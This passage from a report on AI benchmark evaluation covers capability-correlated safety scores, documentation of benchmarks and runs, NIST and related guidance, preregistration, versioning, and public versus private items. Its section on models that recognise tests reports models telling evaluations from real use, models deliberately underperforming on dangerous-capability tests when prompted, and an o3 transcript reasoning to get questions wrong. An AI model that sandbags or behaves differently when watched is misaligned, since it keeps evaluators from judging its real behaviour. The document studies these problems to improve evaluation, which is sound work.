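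If scores on a safety benchmark correlate with capability, that is a good reason to reject a high score as evidence that safety work succeeded, even if the benchmark measures something users want. Ren and colleagues are concerned that a rising score can hide biases and other safety problems that don't improve with capability. The correlation may still reflect a real connection, since a model that knows more can avoid more false statements, and a user who wants accurate answers doesn't care why they are accurate. It is also unsurprising, because the average pair of tasks in Kearns's data had a correlation of 0.64.

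Evaluators can isolate the effect of safety work by comparing models with similar general scores, or the same model before and after the work. If general ability stays the same and the model makes half as many false statements, greater capability probably doesn't explain the improvement. Tests of dangerous abilities, such as hacking, don't need this control because they are meant to track capability.

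### Models that recognise a test

Safety tests are also less reliable if a model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real cases but recognises 80% of the test cases and behaves well in all of those. The test will find misbehaviour in only 2% of cases, and adding more cases of the same kind will not correct this underestimate.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins et al., 2025) measured how well models could tell test transcripts from real ones, using 1,000 examples from 61 datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance, while people reached 0.92. This shows that some models could recognise tests when asked to, but not that they do so unprompted or that it changes their behaviour.

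Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do worse on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping their scores on harmless ones. The models did so, which shows that they can underperform selectively when told to, but not that they would choose to. The o3 transcript that Apollo Research found, in which the model reasoned that it should get some science questions wrong, is better evidence of unprompted underperformance.

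Results from 2026 show that models also respond to cues about which benchmark they are taking. Asadi and colleagues found that naming the dataset in the prompt significantly raised accuracy on questions with the images removed. Kimi K3.1 Pro's use of hidden Terminal-Bench rules also suggests that a model can associate a task with a particular test. Both cases concern scores on ordinary tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about safety tests, where a model that recognises the test might behave better than usual.

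Evaluators can remove obvious cues that the model is being tested, such as file paths that contain the word "benchmark", and run matched versions that differ only in how artificial they look. If the model behaves worse in the more realistic version, the original result was probably too favourable. If it behaves the same in both, it may have recognised both as tests, or neither. Asking the model whether it is being tested doesn't settle this, because the question itself may suggest that it is.

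### Whether broad abilities can be benchmarked at all

Some critics doubt that a benchmark can measure a broad ability such as general intelligence or language understanding. Raji and colleagues argued in 2021 that presenting any dataset as a general-purpose test is misleading, according to Eriksson and colleagues. Every dataset contains specific tasks that particular people chose, and calling it general hides those choices. Without a clear definition of the ability, nobody can tell whether the items cover it. Fairness benchmarks have the same weakness. Blodgett and colleagues examined four and found that they left contested terms such as "stereotype" undefined.

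Kearns replies that researchers don't have to measure a broad ability with a single dataset. They can combine many imperfect benchmarks, just as psychologists estimate traits from many imperfect questions, and the errors tend to average out. If 20 benchmarks each have an independent error of about 5 points, their average has an error of about 1.1 points.

Averaging scores across benchmarks reduces errors only if they are independent. If contamination raises every score by 5 points, the average is also 5 points too high. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base had the highest average of its group over 20 benchmarks, but much of its lead came from tests it had memorised. Benchmarks can share other weaknesses, such as relying on multiple choice or testing only in English.

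No dataset can represent everything people mean by "reasoning", as critics say, but we can test whether a combined score predicts how well models do on tasks that weren't used to compute it. Kearns's factors predicted this better than model size alone did, although all 19 tasks used multiple-choice questions from the same collection. Predicting performance on open-ended work would be much stronger evidence of a broad ability.

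## Documenting a benchmark and its results

A benchmark needs both a benchmark record, which describes the test and is the same for every model, and a result record, which describes one run of one model. Neither can replace the other. For example, the paper that introduces a benchmark may give the temperature its designers used, but a company that announces a score later may have used a different one.

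Designers should document the construct, what the items cover and leave out, where the items and reference answers came from, how the grader works, any known faults, and the version number. For a test of time conversion, they might write that the items cover hours, minutes and seconds but not dates or time zones, and that a program generated 400 of the 500 items from 20 templates. Readers then know that a high score is not evidence about time zones, and evaluators know to cluster the standard errors by template.

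### A record of one run

This is a result record for an invented model on GPQA Diamond. The last column gives a question that someone could later answer from the entry.

| Entry | This run | Later question |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version | 198 questions, with a hash of the file | Did two models take the same test? |
| Model | Model X, version of October 14, 2026 | Has the developer changed the model since? |
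| Provider and date | Developer's own API, November 3–4, 2026 | Could a fault at the provider have lowered the score? |
| Prompt | No worked examples, options shuffled, full text attached | Could a different template explain a gap between two scores? |
| Settings | Temperature 1, high reasoning effort, 64,000 tokens, no tools | Can someone else repeat the run? |
| Tuning | Three prompts compared on 25 GPQA questions outside the Diamond set | Did the evaluator choose the prompt that did best on the test itself? |
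| Attempts | Four per question, 792 in total | Is the score an average or the best of several tries? |
| Grader | Search for the letter after "Answer:", version 1.2 | Would a newer grader give the same score? |
| Unreadable outputs | 6, counted as wrong | How much could formatting or the token limit have cost? |
| Exclusions | None, but 3 attempts rerun after server errors | Did the evaluator drop inconvenient failures? |
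| Score | 690 of 792 correct (87.1%), standard error 2.1 points | Could another model's lead be due to chance? |
| Changes to the plan | Token limit raised from 32,000 after trial outputs were cut off | Which choices did the evaluator make after seeing results? |
| Files | Results for each question public, transcripts on request | Which questions did the model fail, and why? |

Readers can also use the record to calculate figures the evaluator didn't report. For example, if all six unreadable outputs had contained the right answer, the score would have been 87.9%, so formatting can't explain a gap of several points. Another evaluator can use the results for each question to make a paired comparison with a different model.

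If the grader is a model, the record should also include its exact version and prompt. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a US civil rights group, tested whether language models steer homebuyers by race when they recommend houses. Its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) warns that a provider could withdraw the grader model, which would break the evaluation, and recommends planning for a replacement. An evaluator who has saved the outputs can run the old and new graders on the same sample before the old one is withdrawn, and measure how much their verdicts differ.

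### What published records leave out

In *BetterBench* (2024), Reuel, Hardy and colleagues checked how well designers document and maintain their benchmarks. They drew up 46 criteria from the literature and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, researchers and users. They scored 24 benchmarks on each criterion, giving 0, 5, 10 or 15 points, where 10 means the benchmark partly meets the criterion.

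| Stage | Average score out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Design | 10.7 |
| Implementation | 6.1 |
| Documentation | 10.1 |
| Maintenance | 9.7 |

The benchmarks were weakest at the implementation stage, which includes whether other people can run a benchmark and reproduce its results. Seventeen of the 24 benchmarks had no easy-to-run script for reproducing the published results, and another four had a script that reproduced only some of those results. For 14, the designers neither repeated their runs nor reported any uncertainty. MMLU had the lowest overall quality score, 5.5, and GPQA scored 11.0, but model developers reported results on both without mentioning the difference.

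These scores measure how well a benchmark is documented and maintained more than whether it is valid. Every criterion has equal weight, so naming a contact person earns as many points as providing a script that reproduces the results. Reuel and colleagues also left experts in each field to judge whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to, so a well-documented benchmark can still measure the wrong thing.

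Results are documented less thoroughly than benchmarks. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. At least one basic detail needed to reproduce the score was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported a result, the outside evaluators had provided 16.6% of these details and the developers none. Some settings may have been published but lost when the results were converted to a common format, so the figures partly measure how easy the information is to find.

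Other evaluators had rarely checked the scores. The results for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark came from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

Developers also choose which benchmarks to mention. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. The announcements highlighted 231 benchmarks, of which 63.2% were each used by only one developer and 38.5% appeared in only one release. A few, such as GPQA Diamond and the mathematics test AIME 2025, were widely used. Developers also described the same benchmark as a test of different abilities, depending on what they wanted to say about their model.

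Some of this variety is expected, because the releases included models that generate images, audio or video. The study also left out model cards and technical reports, where developers may have published more results. But Baack and colleagues counted variants such as "HumanEval" and "HumanEval pass@1" as one benchmark, so even two scores under the same name may not be comparable. They conclude that the highlighted benchmarks now serve mainly to tell a story of progress. The counts can't establish the developers' motives, but they show that readers of announcements can seldom compare two developers' models on many of the same tests.

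### Guidance and who has to follow it

NIST, the US standards institute, published a draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2) on January 30, 2026. The draft came from CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary, and invited comments until March 31. No final version seems to exist yet; NIST's list of updates for the centre showed none in early December.

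The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on that draft for its *Best Practice* guide, which is aimed at third-party evaluators. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the guide in July as the network's first. Researchers have also proposed BenchmarkCards, a standard form for benchmark records, and Evaluation Cards, which combine such records with results. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose that evaluators register their plans in advance.

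| Guidance | What it asks evaluators or designers to do | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | State the objective and construct, document the settings, report uncertainty, consider sharing results for each item, limit claims to what the test supports | Nobody |
| International Network's guide | Document what each chosen benchmark measures, validate automatic grading against people, record every change to the procedure | Nobody |
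| BenchmarkCards | Describe a benchmark in a standard form | Nobody |
| PREP-Eval | Register goals, design and plan, then justify any deviation | Nobody, unless a contract requires it |
| Evaluation Cards | Link each score to its settings, its benchmark and whoever reported it | Nobody, and every field is optional |

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a binding rule. According to the International Network, the code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result does not come from a fault in the test), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility (the result can be repeated). These requirements apply to companies that have signed the code.

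NIST's draft is the broadest. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that the draft treats internet access as an especially important decision, because a model might search for the answers. The draft also recommends publishing transcripts, but only as an "emerging practice". The International Network's guide leaves out how to build a benchmark, how to interpret the results and the particular problems of testing agents, so it helps mainly with the result record. It does recommend that evaluators who adjust a prompt or rubric write down what they changed, why, and how the results changed. Canada's ISED, in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, extends similar principles to evaluations that are not automated.

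Voluntary forms have had poor uptake, partly because evaluators have to copy the same information into each one. Evaluation Cards therefore take most of their content from existing sources, including Auto-BenchmarkCards, which uses a language model to draft benchmark records from papers and data repositories and then checks the drafts for factual consistency. Even so, the median benchmark had only 10.7% of its fields filled in, because software can't extract information that was never documented.

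Evaluation Cards help readers trace a vague claim to its source. For example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" could refer to several tests. The card shows that the score is accuracy on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, as reported by Artificial Analysis.

### Registering a plan before the run

A perfect result record doesn't prevent selective reporting, because it covers only a run the evaluator chose to publish. Suppose a company compares its model with an equally good competitor on 20 benchmarks. By chance, its model will lead on about ten. If the company publishes only those ten, every score can be accurate and fully documented, and readers will still wrongly conclude that its model is better.

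Carro and colleagues point out that recent reports from the largest developers contain little about why they chose their benchmarks or whether they ran others. Under PREP-Eval, evaluators register their goals, evaluation design and plan before they run anything. They may change the plan, but must document and justify each change. The idea comes from medicine. After drug developers had often hidden evidence that a drug was ineffective or had side effects, most countries began requiring researchers to register the methods and analysis plans of clinical trials.

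Registering an evaluation plan in advance protects against making choices to suit the results, such as which metric to report or which rivals to include. Splitting the items into tuning and evaluation sets doesn't protect against this. Registration is less effective when a developer can test its model privately and then register only the evaluations it expects to go well. A plan is more convincing if an outside evaluator registers it before getting access to the model.

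Some useful analyses can't be planned in detail. Nobody would have registered a search for refusals on Cybench before reading the transcripts that contained them. Unplanned findings are still worth reporting if readers can tell which analyses the evaluator planned in advance.

### Versions and changelogs

Correcting a benchmark creates a new test, so scores from before and after the correction are not comparable. Suppose 20 of a benchmark's 200 items have wrong reference answers. Model A passes 160 items, none of them among the 20, and scores 80%. The designers correct the 20 answers, and model B then scores 84% on the new version. If A's original outputs were right on 16 of the 20 corrected items, A would score 176 out of 200 on the new version, or 88%, which is higher than B's score.

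Reuel and colleagues, in *BetterBench*, recommend marking small changes, such as the removal of a faulty prompt, with a version number for the task, and releasing a new version of the benchmark after large ones. Epoch AI did the latter when it corrected FrontierMath. A changelog should identify each affected item, with the date, the reason and the kind of change, because the kind of change determines how to update an old score:

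| Change | How to update an old score |
|---|---|
| Corrected reference answer or grader | Regrade the saved outputs |
| Removed item | Leave it out and recalculate from the results for each item |
| Reworded question, new item or new prompt template | Run the model on the affected items again |

Benchmarks that regularly replace their items to limit contamination need the most reruns, which Baack and colleagues count as a drawback of this approach. If the provider has withdrawn a model, it can't be rerun. Its old score is then valid only for the old version of the benchmark, and a leaderboard should show it separately.

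Designers should also assign a new version number when they change the model grader, even if no item has changed, because a new grader can alter the ranking, as it did on Omni-MATH. When they stop maintaining a benchmark, they should mark it as retired and archive the data, code and documentation so that people can still check old results.

### Public or private items

Published items and transcripts let outsiders find mistakes. Several teams were able to audit Humanity's Last Exam because its questions are public. Most of FrontierMath is private, and many of its errors remained until Epoch AI's own review. But publishing items makes contamination more likely.

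Transcripts contain the question and often a full solution, so publishing them exposes private items and, even for a public benchmark, adds worked answers that a model could learn from. But some failures are visible only in transcripts. When researchers at Princeton University checked tau-bench transcripts against a list of rules, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, which a final accuracy score doesn't distinguish from other failures. The researchers want NIST to treat the release of transcripts as a precondition for meaningful safety evaluation of agents.

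Gated access is a compromise between publishing a benchmark's items and transcripts on the open web and keeping them private. The benchmark's owner gives them only to people who identify themselves, explain their purpose and agree not to republish them. Researchers can then check the items, and web scrapers are less likely to collect them as training data. Gating fails if one person posts a copy, and it doesn't stop a company from receiving the items when evaluators test its model through its API. It also lets the owner decide who may look for errors, which is a problem if the owner turns critics away.

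A stricter arrangement is to keep the items on the evaluator's own computers. In July, NIST (2026) began such a programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, where developers can volunteer models for testing on hidden data in an isolated environment. This protects better against contamination, but outsiders have to trust that NIST's items and reference answers are sound.

Benchmark owners can reduce that reliance on trust without publishing the whole test. They can release pass or fail results by item number, which allows paired comparisons without revealing the questions. They can let an independent team audit a random sample of items and publish the error rate. They can also publish some items with their transcripts and replace those items in the next version.
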